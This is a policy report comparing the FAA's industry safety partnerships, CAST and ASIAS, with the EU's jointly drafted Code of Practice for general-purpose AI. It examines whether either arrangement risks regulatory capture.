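# Industry-regulator safety partnerships in US aviation and the jointly drafted EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

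## The two arrangements and the meaning of regulatory capture

An industry-regulator safety partnership is a standing arrangement in which a regulator and the firms it oversees look for dangers together and agree what to do about them. The best-known example is in US aviation, where airlines, aircraft makers, unions and the regulator have worked this way since 1997. In 2024 and 2025 the European Union tried something related for artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had independent experts write a Code of Practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models (those that can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT). About a thousand participants commented on the drafts, and the developers also attended separate workshops. Both arrangements rest on the belief that firms know things about their products that a regulator would struggle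 to find out alone, and both put the regulator in regular, friendly contact with companies it may one day have to punish.

### The aviation partnership

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes US aviation safety rules, certifies airlines and aircraft, inspects them and penalises violations. It also runs the country's air traffic control, so a joint study might find hazards in the FAA's own operations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents. It cannot make rules, but it issues recommendations, which the FAA must answer but may decline to adopt.

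The airlines are legally responsible for operating safely, and they hold most of the useful evidence, such as flight recordings and crew reports. Pilots' unions, the largest of which is the Air Line Pilots Association, negotiate crews' pay and conditions. The unions' agreement matters to any safety programme because the recordings and reports concern their members, who have little reason to admit a mistake if they could lose their jobs for it.

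The FAA and the industry founded the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to cut airline deaths. Its members study evidence about accidents and risks, then agree on "safety enhancements", which are measures such as new equipment, training or procedures. By August 2018 they had adopted more than 100, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

Much of the evidence now comes from Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme that has pooled airline and government safety data since 2007. The non-profit MITRE Corporation holds the airlines' confidential records as a trusted third party and removes the names of the airline, the crew and the flight before others see the results. In 2018 the contributors included 46 scheduled airlines, and the operators supplying data accounted for 99 per cent of US air carrier commercial operations.

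Airlines carry out CAST's measures voluntarily, but the FAA expects each carrier to have considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identify. An inspector who finds that a carrier has not done so may schedule extra surveillance.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. These duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

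Every provider has four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the law as it stood in July 2026:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and hand this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
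- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers that release a model under a free licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. They include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights, according to the definition that accompanies artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing.

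Article 55 adds duties for the providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with protocols "reflecting the state of the art" (RGPD, *Article 55*), which includes deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and track and report serious incidents. Another duty concerns cybersecurity. The language is too general to show a provider which tests to run, how often to run them, or how much risk is too much.

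Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill that gap. The AI Office, part of the Commission, encourages and facilitates the drafting. It may invite providers to take part, and civil society groups, academics and independent experts may support the work. The legislature therefore chose to allow the regulated companies to participate, so they did not have to lobby the AI Office for a place, although the terms of their participation were still open.

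Until July 2026, the article allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that power, though Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states, and publishes its assessment of the code's adequacy.

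The AI Office also supervises the providers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the office has had the power to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and outside evaluation of models, while another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

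### What signing the Code does in law

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind a company whether or not it signs.

A signatory gains an agreed way to show that it meets those duties. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and says they will benefit from "increased trust". It also promised that, at the start, the AI Office would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

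Signing the Code does not give a company immunity or a legal presumption that it complies. Article 53 reserves that presumption for companies that follow a European harmonised standard, which is a formal technical standard separate from the Code. A signatory may also withdraw at any time.

A company that doesn't sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis", in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, and its drafters' choices about what to include affect those companies too.

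The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in some other way that it complies on transparency and copyright.

### Studying hazards and writing rules

Shared hazard analysis is joint work in which a regulator and several firms examine pooled evidence and agree which hazards matter and what to do about them. The FAA gives an example involving the system that warns airline pilots when they fly too close to terrain. Voluntary reports from many firms, pooled in ASIAS, showed that the system sometimes gave warnings that pilots took to be wrong or overcautious, and that pilots were becoming desensitised to them. Analysts worked out what triggered the false warnings, and the regulator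 and industry jointly adopted two safety enhancements through CAST in response. Reports of nuisance warnings then fell, though the FAA is describing its own success and does not say by how much.

In co-regulation, the state works out the details of rules with the regulated firms, under a law that the state enforces. It sits between self-regulation, in which firms write and police their own rules, and ordinary regulation, in which officials write the rules after hearing comments. The Code is a slightly unusual form of co-regulation because the AI Office appointed independent experts to draft it. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a March 2025 description of the process, providers commented in the general meetings and, as "the main addressees of the Code", also met the experts in dedicated workshops.

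The basic difference is that CAST and ASIAS study hazards under existing rules, while the people who drafted the Code were settling the detail of new ones. FAA regulations bind an airline whatever CAST agrees. A comparison therefore has to look for industry influence in different places. In rule-writing, a company has a stake in particular words, and its influence shows up as a deleted test or a weakened duty, which outsiders can find by comparing the published drafts. In a joint study of hazards, influence would be harder to see. A danger might never reach the agenda, the FAA might not write a regulation because a voluntary measure seems good enough, or an inspector might let a violation pass to keep the reports coming.

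### Regulatory capture

The bad outcome is usually called regulatory capture, a term people use loosely. In the classic account, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industry acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Broadly, he reasoned that the state can do things for an industry that the industry can't do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors or propping up prices. A few firms that each stand to gain a lot will organise to win these favours and offer money and votes in return. Millions of customers who each lose a little won't organise to stop them, so on this view capture is the normal condition of regulation.

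Stigler also proposed detecting capture by looking at who gains from a policy and inferring from this what policymakers intended. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, regard this test as far too easy to satisfy. They cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that any regulation shifts income from some people to others, so a search for winners always succeeds. An industry may benefit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because the rule serves both the public and the industry.

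Carpenter and Moss use a stricter definition, in which capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore define the public interest specifically enough that evidence or argument could refute the definition. They should also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that deliberate industry action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring intent may lead them to miss some real cases, but they think finding capture where there is none is a far more common error at present.

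The standard is hard to meet. They write that the closest US case, also from aviation, is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. Even there they see reason to question the inference. The Board was also an economic regulator that could shut out competitors, which is the kind of favour Stigler had in mind. In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter argue that the view that incumbents inevitably obtain barriers to entry has become harder to reconcile with the facts, particularly since the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation. With a safety regulator, the more natural worry is that firms will weaken the rules.

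Carpenter and Moss also separate strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with the policy and the agency completely replaced. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but some benefit remains. The serious accusation in both cases is weak capture, because hardly anyone argues that flying would be safer without the FAA, or that Europe should respond to a flawed Code by dropping Article 55.

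The test has a fairly clear starting point for the Code. If one takes the Act as the elected legislature's statement of the public interest, a Code with weaker commitments than Articles 53 and 55 require moves away from that interest, and the remaining question is whether providers caused this. In aviation, the starting point is fewer deaths at a bearable cost, but it is hard to show what the FAA would have done without the partnership.

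### The positions and the factual disputes

The FAA holds that collaboration is the most effective way to find and fix safety problems before they cause accidents. Critics of the aviation partnership argue that a regulator that depends on airlines' goodwill for information will be slow to punish them or require expensive changes.

On the European side, Andrews collected reactions to the Code from July 2025 in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, praised the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called it overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. Civil society and safety groups had complained during the drafting that the experts deferred too much to technology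 companies, and several members of the European Parliament objected to late changes that, in their view, weakened the text. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the drafters struck the right balance, because a text can require burdensome paperwork and still be weak on the risks that matter most.

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much cost a given gain in safety justifies, but much of it depends on three questions of fact.

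1. What caused the fall in US airline deaths? The FAA reports that fatality risk, a measure that takes account of how many of the people aboard die, fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST, but in the same passage it also credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities". If those others did most of the work, the main argument for the partnership shrinks.

2. Does pooled data lead to action? By the FAA's account, ASIAS data lay behind the last 22 safety enhancements that CAST had adopted by 2018. The hard test is the collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people and raised the question of what the authorities could already have known from the records they held.

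3. Does the Code pool any evidence at all? Signatories have a joint taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, but its stated purpose is the coherent application of the Code. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check. The same newsletter reports that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where these had affected the EU, questions that a working pool of incident data would largely have answered already.

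## How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team chooses safety measures

From July 1994 to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. These figures come from a history of CAST in *AeroSafety World* (2007) by Robert Matthews, an FAA safety analyst who had worked with the team for a decade. The magazine's publisher, the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, is a CAST member, so this is a supporters' account. Matthews describes a crisis of public confidence in flying, which growing air traffic threatened to deepen. Congress's auditors, the GAO, estimated in *Aviation Safety* (2000) that commercial aviation, which had averaged six fatal accidents a year in 1994–96, could have nine a year by 2007 if flying grew as forecast and the accident rate stayed the same.

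### Two commissions and a merger

The White House responded in August 1996 with a commission on aviation safety and security under Vice President Al Gore. In February 1997 the commission set the goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years, which many observers thought impossible. It also wanted the FAA and the industry to draw up a joint plan, starting with existing safety recommendations that nobody had fully carried out.

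Congress had its own body, the National Civil Aviation Review Commission, led by the former congressman Norman Mineta. It backed the same 80 per cent goal and joint approach, and asked for performance measures and milestones to track the plan's progress.

By then the FAA was working on a response that became its Safer Skies initiative, and manufacturers and airlines had formed an Industry Safety Strategies Team to work on their own. The FAA, NASA and the industry team merged their efforts into one group, then decided it would not work without the Department of Defense and the unions. The enlarged group took the name CAST and adopted the Gore commission's goal.

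### Who sits on CAST and how it agrees

CAST has one co-chair from government and one from industry. By 2007 its members included Boeing, Airbus, the engine makers, the main US airline associations, two US pilots' unions and the air traffic controllers' union. Its government members were the FAA, NASA, the Department of Defense and the Canadian and European authorities. AeroSafety World's published list of members doesn't include the NTSB or any passenger group.

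Each member sends senior officials who have the authority to commit their organisation to specific actions. They may need to consult colleagues first, but once they agree to a measure, the other members expect them to act on it. Supporters make this a large part of their case because the people who approve a CAST measure control the budgets, cockpits and training courses it will affect, while many other committees produce sound recommendations that someone else has to carry out.

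The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) decides by consensus. According to its *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction* (2001), when CAST approves a plan, the representatives and their organisations have reviewed it, commented on it and agreed to it. An airline association that thinks a measure is too expensive can therefore object before anyone is committed to it. Supporters say this is why members keep their commitments. But a measure that one important member cannot accept is presumably unlikely to get through in its original form.

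The discussions are confidential. Representatives may raise any issue and speak bluntly, and CAST can't pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent.

Smaller teams do the detailed work. The team that produced the 2001 report had 22 members, 12 of whom worked for the FAA. The rest came mostly from airlines, aircraft makers, pilots' unions and the main airline association. Its co-chairs were a training director at Northwest Airlines and the manager of the FAA's air transportation division.

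### From accident reports to proposed remedies

CAST started with the three kinds of accident that killed the most people. One was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground or water, apparently without realising the danger. The other two were loss of control in flight and accidents during approach and landing. GAO found that these three kinds accounted for 58 of the 85 fatal accidents in US commercial aviation between 1988 and 1997.

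For each kind of accident, CAST appointed a joint safety analysis team to work out what had gone wrong and propose remedies. A joint safety implementation team then chose among the remedies and planned how to carry them out.

The first analysis team began studying controlled flight into terrain in the autumn of 1997. It took ten well-documented accident reports by official investigators in several countries and broke each accident into a sequence of events. At each point, it identified what someone had done wrong or failed to do, including problems the original investigators had not spelled out. It then proposed remedies, which CAST calls interventions, and estimated how effective each would be. The team checked its results against earlier studies by other bodies, including the UN's aviation agency.

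The approach-and-landing team, which started in the summer of 1998, made accidents easier to compare by adding a step that reduced the problems from individual crashes to a standard list of "problem statements". In an invented example, if two reports described crews who kept descending while arguing about where they were, the team might record both under one statement about descending when unsure of position. That statement would fit one of the team's actual proposals, that airlines should have a procedure for climbing to a safe altitude if even one crew member is uncertain of the aircraft's position.

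The teams produced 106 proposals on controlled flight into terrain, 192 on approach and landing (63 of them inherited from the terrain team) and 292 on loss of control. At this stage, at least, the presence of airlines and the FAA did not prevent proposals that must have been uncomfortable for them. Those on approach and landing included strict enforcement of limits on pilots' working hours, more inspection of maintenance subcontractors, and a call for the FAA to make sure that its inspectors have current qualifications on the aircraft they oversee.

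### How the scoring works

No one could carry out all 192 proposals at once, so the next step was to rank them. The analysis team had already scored 171 of them for overall effectiveness, on a scale of up to 6, based on how well each would have prevented the accidents the team had studied. Eight scored zero.

The implementation team sorted all 192 into 20 projects with common themes, such as aircraft design or crew training. Groups of three or four specialists then assessed how feasible each proposal was in the United States, using six tests:

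- technical: can anyone build it or do it?
- financial: can someone pay for it?
- operational: will it fit into the system and produce results?
- schedule: can people finish it in the time available?
- regulatory: can it go ahead without a lengthy regulatory process?
- sociological: will the public accept it?

The feasibility score is the average of the six and runs from 1 to 3. The whole team went over the specialists' numbers and changed some of them to reach a consensus. It then calculated each proposal's priority:

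**priority = overall effectiveness × feasibility**

The highest possible score is therefore 18. The team ranked the 192 proposals and set a cutoff of 5.1, which 46 of them met. A project counted as high priority if it contained at least one of those 46. The table gives some of the team's scores.

| Proposal | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design checklists so that critical items take priority | 5 | 2.8 | 14.2 |
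| Fit terrain-warning equipment to new and existing aircraft | 5 | 2.2 | 10.8 |
| Set clear limits at which crews must abandon an unstable approach | 4 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Keep manuals complete, accurate and available | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Service nose-wheel struts for cold weather as the maker recommends | 1.7 | 3 | 5.1 |
| *Cutoff* | | | *5.1* |
| Train crews in the most realistic class of simulator before they fly the line | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
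| Account for realistic rest when setting crew rest rules | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

(Some products look slightly off because the published scores are rounded.)

The scoring method limits how much feasibility can affect the outcome. A proposal with an effectiveness of 5 passes the cutoff unless it gets the lowest possible mark on all six feasibility tests, while a proposal with an effectiveness below 1.7 cannot pass, however feasible it is. Between those scores, feasibility matters a good deal. For example, servicing nose-wheel struts passed the cutoff and simulator training did not, although the analysis team thought simulator training would prevent more accidents.

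The crew rest proposal is more relevant to industry influence. It had the same effectiveness score as the proposal about manuals, and with the same feasibility score it would have passed comfortably. One of the six tests is whether a measure can avoid a lengthy regulatory process, which puts any proposal for a new rule at a disadvantage. The ranked list shows only the average of the tests, so readers cannot tell whether this test caused the proposal to fail.

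The implementation team tried to fit low-scoring proposals into the approved projects where that did not take too much time or money, and it said that other bodies were already dealing with most of the rest. But crew rest fell under the project on airlines' safety culture, and the summary of that project's plan contains no action on it. The method favours measures that members can agree on and carry out fairly soon, and leaves slow or contested rules for the FAA to make under its ordinary powers.

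This method is not very precise, because the scores are expert judgements and the team chose the cutoff when it could already see which proposals would fall on either side. But the formula makes people write down their judgements, so colleagues can challenge them. Outsiders can too, since the team asked CAST to treat its report as a public document.

### The example of terrain-warning equipment

American Airlines flight 965 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 while approaching to land, killing 159 people. US airliners had carried a ground proximity warning system since the 1970s, but the standard equipment did not check the terrain ahead. A newer version did, and could warn the crew well before they reached high ground.

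In the approach-and-landing exercise this equipment scored 5 for effectiveness and about 2.2 for feasibility. The listed priority of 10.8 fits a total of 13 points across the six feasibility tests:

**5 × (13 ÷ 6) = 10.8**

That was the third-highest score of the 192. Because its effectiveness was rated 5, the equipment would have passed the cutoff with almost any feasibility score, so airlines' worries about the cost of refitting old aircraft could not have ruled it out at this stage. The implementation team for controlled flight into terrain had already adopted the equipment as a project.

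The other steps towards requiring the equipment happened largely outside CAST. After the Cali crash, the NTSB recommended that the FAA examine the new equipment and require it if it worked. The FAA commissioned two studies from a government research centre, which found that the equipment could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the accidents analysed. In March 2000 the FAA issued a rule that made it compulsory, with a final deadline of March 2005. Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, told CAST that no US-registered aeroplane with the equipment had yet had an accident of this kind, and called it a "stunning success".

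Potter worked for the FAA and had served on the implementation team, and he was writing only 14 months after the deadline, a short time over which to judge such a rare event. The record is still impressive, but it is a slightly awkward example of what voluntary cooperation can do, because official investigators recommended the equipment and a regulation forced airlines to fit it. CAST gave the equipment priority and got the companies that would pay for it to agree that it was worth having. That may well have made the rule easier to introduce, but the available sources do not show by how much.

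### Commitment and follow-up

A high score does not commit CAST's members to a project. For each project that survives the ranking, the implementation team first writes an outline. CAST approves the outlines and asks for detailed plans that name organisations, dates and resources. Members then check with their own organisations that the resources are available before CAST gives final approval. The measures then become safety enhancements, and the members start work.

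In the approach-and-landing exercise, 13 of the 20 projects ranked as high priority. The terrain team had already covered several, and another needed more research, which left five new projects. FAA offices led four of these, so CAST's plans included a good share of work for the regulator as well as requests to airlines.

Progress was slow by most standards. The analysis team began in the summer of 1998, and the implementation team issued its report nearly three years later, in May 2001. Rosenkrans (2015) reported in *Partners and Programs* that a later team, which had worked on loss of control since 2010, chose some technologies that might not be in wide use until 2035.

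CAST's crew training project shows how it follows up a voluntary measure. The airline association was to write a training guide by June 2001. In August, the FAA would send out a bulletin "strongly recommending" that airlines cover the guide's topics. Airlines would not have to change their training, but the FAA would find out in October which ones were not covering the topics, and it would check again in August 2002.

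CAST cannot order its members to act or fine them for missing deadlines. Each project's lead organisation reports progress and missed tasks to a central measurement team, which reports to CAST. A member that misses a commitment has to explain why to the other organisations that agreed to it. An airline that has failed even to consider a risk identified by CAST may also face the extra FAA surveillance described earlier. If persuasion fails and the hazard is serious enough, the FAA can still write a rule, as it did with terrain-warning equipment.

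This may not have worked well in the early years. GAO concluded in 2000 that the tracking system for commercial aviation was not detailed enough to ensure that members carried out the approved measures. Of the five Safer Skies teams that had begun to carry out measures (two of them in commercial aviation), only one had found a way to tell whether its measures were working. GAO accepted that fatal accidents are too rare to show whether a single measure works, but said the teams needed other indicators.

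Some actions in the 2001 plan would have been hard to check in any case, such as making airline chief executives "more visible and more effective" in promoting a safety culture. Three of the maintenance project's four actions were to publish FAA guidance, with completion dates between March 1997 and April 1998, before the approach-and-landing team had begun. The project's stated purpose was to re-emphasise existing rules and procedures. That may have been worth doing, but it makes it harder to say what CAST added.

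### The cost and the estimated benefit

By October 2007 CAST had developed 65 safety enhancements, and members had completed 40 of them. The magazine AeroSafety World puts the cost of the approved plan to government and industry at $540 million over 13 years. It estimates that the plan had reduced the risk of fatal accidents by 73 per cent by autumn 2007, just short of the Gore commission's goal.

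The 73 per cent figure is an estimate of the risk removed, not a comparison of crash counts before and after. CAST's measurement team weighted each accident in a set from 1987 to 2000 by its severity. It then estimated how much of each accident's risk the safety enhancements would remove, given how far members had carried them out. In an invented set of two accidents with weights of 1 and 0.2, measures that would have halved the risk of the first and done nothing about the second would remove 0.5 out of 1.2, or about 42 per cent of the total.

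This is a reasonable way to compare measures when accidents are rare, but the result depends on the team's own estimates of how well its measures work. It is also an estimate of fatality risk, whereas the Gore commission's goal was about the fatal accident rate. GAO noted in 2000 that the officials involved had not agreed on how to measure progress towards that goal.

The same team calculated that accidents cost airlines an average of $90 per flight, or about $1.05 billion a year nationwide, and that the plan would cut the cost per flight to $32. That would save more than $670 million a year, more than the plan's total cost. Even if the estimated saving were several times too high, the plan would pay for itself within a few years.

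CAST gets these returns partly by rejecting proposals that would have cost a great deal for little extra benefit. It asks for a good "return on safety" before it commits money. Supporters consider this sensible, since money spent on a trivial risk can't be spent on a serious one. But this means the organisations that will pay for the measures help decide which are too expensive.

FAA officials cite a larger achievement, the 83 per cent fall in fatality risk mentioned earlier. One passage in the FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) attributes that fall to CAST's cooperative approach. The National Aeronautic Association gave CAST the 2008 Collier Trophy, a prestigious US aerospace prize, for its part in the improvement. But other things were changing over the same years. In *Safer Skies*, the pilots' union ALPA, itself a CAST member, asked whether better crew training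 and other safety programmes might explain the falling accident rate.

### Why supporters think the design works

The 80 per cent goal mattered because small, scattered improvements could not achieve it. CAST had to focus on the accidents that killed the most people, and members had a reason to drop favoured projects that would contribute little to the goal. Turbulence, for instance, had caused only four deaths in 50 years. CAST did set up a turbulence team in late 1999, because turbulence caused the largest share of serious injuries, but by then teams were already working on the three largest causes of death.

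Starting from accident reports also helped. An airline, a manufacturer and a union may each prefer to blame somebody else for a crash, but this is harder when an investigator has already written a detailed account. It was an advantage that the reports came from outside the partnership, but it also meant that CAST depended on bodies like the NTSB to establish what had happened without asking the industry to agree.

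The absence of penalties is more contentious. Matthews says trust is essential because representatives will describe a problem candidly only if what they say stays confidential. That seems right, since a union official would be foolish to discuss how pilots skip checklist items if the FAA could use the conversation against them. But the same habit of trust could make FAA inspectors too lenient elsewhere, and CAST's method doesn't settle whether it does.

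Even with good cooperation, the method was limited because it relied on crashes that had already happened. GAO warned that past accidents may not be a reliable guide to future ones. As the deadliest types of accident became rarer, there were also fewer crashes to study. The team on runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle strays onto a runway in use, was the first to begin shifting its focus to incidents, including ones in which nobody was hurt.

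That shift required information held mostly by the airlines. The approach-and-landing team had proposed that airlines, manufacturers and regulators set up a programme to share it. The implementation team gave the proposal 2.8 out of 3 for feasibility, but the proposal never received an effectiveness score, so it was not ranked.

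## How airlines pool confidential flight data

CAST never ranked the information-sharing programme that its approach-and-landing team had proposed, but in 2007 the FAA and the industry started one called ASIAS. It began with a small group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government bodies. The FAA (2020) told Congress that the group first had to agree on how to govern the programme and protect the data, because participants would not share anything sensitive until those protections existed.

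ASIAS analysts mostly study flights that ended safely. A crew may descend too steeply or hear a false alarm and still land without trouble, so no accident investigator writes a report. Such flights are far more common than crashes, so they can reveal a hazard before anyone dies, but only if someone collects the records and can compare them across airlines.

### The records from a single flight

An airliner's systems record its speed, height and other flight data throughout a flight. In a voluntary programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely downloads and analyses these recordings. It might search for every flight that was still descending too fast shortly before landing. The recordings show what the aircraft did but often not why.

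A crew may explain an event through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which lets airline employees report safety problems, including their own violations, to the airline and the FAA without fear of legal or disciplinary reprisal. A pilot who came in too fast might explain that a controller had kept the aircraft high until very late. If nobody else noticed the mistake, the pilot's report may be the only account of how it happened.

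These reports are a poor guide to how often something happens. An increase might mean that a problem is getting worse, or only that more pilots are reporting it. MITRE, the non-profit that holds the data, acknowledges this bias and treats the reports as indicators of possible risk, to be read alongside data that doesn't depend on voluntary reporting.

Some of that other data comes from air traffic control. The FAA supplies radar tracks, controllers' voluntary reports and the reports that air traffic staff must file after certain occurrences. Analysts can add weather records and recordings of radio calls.

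The quality of the data varies a good deal. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, audited the programme in *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). One airline told the auditors that it captured only 60 to 75 per cent of its flight data each month because it lacked maintenance staff to download the rest. Airlines also categorised similar employee reports differently. Of the 44 airlines then in ASIAS, 39 supplied pilots' reports but only four supplied reports from cabin crew. The FAA and MITRE could ask airlines to improve but could not require it, because the programmes were voluntary.

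### How MITRE holds and combines the data

Each participant signs an agreement with MITRE on storing, using and sharing the data. According to ASIAS, companies still own the data they submit, and other participants cannot look at it directly. MITRE has no airline or aircraft business, so it gains nothing if the data embarrasses an airline, and it cannot fine anyone.

However, MITRE does this work through a federally funded research centre that it runs for the FAA, so it is not entirely separate from the regulator. Airlines seem to accept this, probably because they care less about who funds the data's custodian than about whether it can punish them or leak their records to a rival.

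As of 2013, airlines removed company and crew names from their data before sending it. MITRE's intake process also removes details that would identify a particular flight, such as the aircraft's registration number.

De-identification makes it harder to combine sources. A pilot's report is much more useful if an analyst can compare it with the recording and radar track of the same flight, but matching them requires details that MITRE is supposed to remove. The FAA says that special procedures encrypt and remove flight-specific information before the sources are combined. Presumably an encrypted label can show that two records belong to the same flight without identifying the flight.

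The FAA calls this combination "fusion". It starts with a "threaded track", which joins radar data from departure, cruise and arrival into one continuous path. Analysts then attach the flight recording, any employee reports and other information to that path. The FAA finished a demonstration in September 2015 and a working prototype in 2017, but analysts were still merging the sources by hand in March 2020. An automated system was due to begin operating in 2021.

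### Who decides what to study

For most of the programme's life, an executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions had to approve every analysis, so neither the regulator nor a competing airline could search an airline's records at will. The board assigned a study team to each analysis and passed its recommendations to the relevant safety team. Recommendations on airline hazards went to CAST, which decided whether industry or government should act.

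A "directed study" examines one issue in depth. By January 2013, in the programme's sixth year, the FAA had completed only seven. Analysts also search for hazards nobody has noticed yet and run short preliminary studies to see whether a suspected problem deserves more work.

They also track known risks continuously. If CAST asks airlines to adopt a new procedure for unstable approaches, it can see whether such approaches become less common. Pooled flight data can therefore supply the indicators that GAO found missing in 2000.

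ASIAS also gives airlines benchmarks, which are averages for similar airlines, without revealing any other airline's individual results. If 12 in every 1,000 of an airline's approaches are unstable, the airline needs a benchmark to tell whether this is unusual. An average of six would give it a reason to look at its training or its routes. If the average is 15, the cause may be something that all the airlines share, such as the design of an approach path. The NBAA, which represents business aviation, offers this comparison to operators as a reason to join.

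Some of the best leads on safety problems still come from conversation. Twice a year, more than 500 airline safety professionals attend a closed meeting called InfoShare, where they describe problems they have encountered and how they responded. ASIAS analysts then search the pooled data for signs that any of these problems are more widespread.

### False terrain warnings, from report to remedy

The study of false terrain warnings described earlier, for example, began with an increase in reports of them in Northern California, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. Accident reports would not have revealed the pattern, since a false warning normally ends in a safe landing.

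Analysts used the findings from California to look for other places in the country with frequent warnings. A single airline could have found where its own crews heard them, but it would have struggled to tell whether its equipment or the local air routes caused them. Records from many airlines make this easier, because a problem that every airline has over the same hills is unlikely to be caused by one fleet's equipment.

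After CAST adopted its two safety enhancements, it could track whether warnings became less common, and the FAA says they did.

Shared hazard analysis succeeded here, but the case was fairly easy because airlines, pilots and the FAA all wanted fewer false alarms, and nobody had to admit to breaking a rule. We learn much less from it about what happens when the data reveal a problem that is expensive to fix or bad practice at one large airline.

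The FAA also quotes Michael Quiello, a United Airlines vice president and CAST's industry co-chair, as saying that a later set of safety enhancements was the first CAST had approved against a systemic risk without an earlier fatal accident. Acting before a fatal accident was the main improvement ASIAS was supposed to make on CAST's original method.

### What the FAA may see and what it may do

ASIAS rules allow participants to use the data only to find, monitor and reduce system-wide safety problems, never to punish. This restriction applies to the pooled data, so the FAA can presumably still act on a violation that an inspector discovers another way. The risk with any such promise is that companies will volunteer information to escape penalties they deserve.

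The FAA sees the results of approved studies, but few of its staff can use the confidential parts of the system. In 2013 the FAA had about 70 accounts, mostly for people working with CAST, the executive board or the programme's management. Inspectors could join a study relevant to the airline they oversaw if they accepted strict non-disclosure rules. They could also attend InfoShare, but the FAA did not give them copies of the slides.

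An inspector may still know a good deal about one airline. The FAA told the auditors that inspectors already had access to the voluntary programmes at the airlines they oversee, although the auditors described this access as something some airlines choose to allow. Inspectors mostly lacked a way to compare their airline with others, so they might know that it had reported 30 cases of a certain error but not whether this was typical.

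There is also legal protection against the public release of volunteered information. The airlines' raw records sit with MITRE, not in FAA files. For information that does reach the FAA, a federal statute and the regulation that implements it, 14 CFR Part 193, allow the agency to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA has to issue an order for each kind of information and explain its reasons. Under Part 193, it must find that:

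- people provide the information voluntarily;
- the information concerns safety or security;
- disclosure would discourage people from providing it;
- receiving it helps the FAA do its job;
- withholding it is consistent with the FAA's safety responsibilities.

The agency has used this power for years. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003) protects employees' reports from disclosure, since few pilots would describe their mistakes if a newspaper could request the report. The FAA's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005) extends protection to what the agency learns about voluntary compliance with CAST's measures. The 2005 order reduces accountability more, because CAST's measures are mostly voluntary and the order makes it hard for passengers to find out which airlines have carried them out.

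### Growth, and the case for a neutral custodian

ASIAS grew quickly at first. The figures below come from the two Inspector General audits and the FAA's report to Congress.

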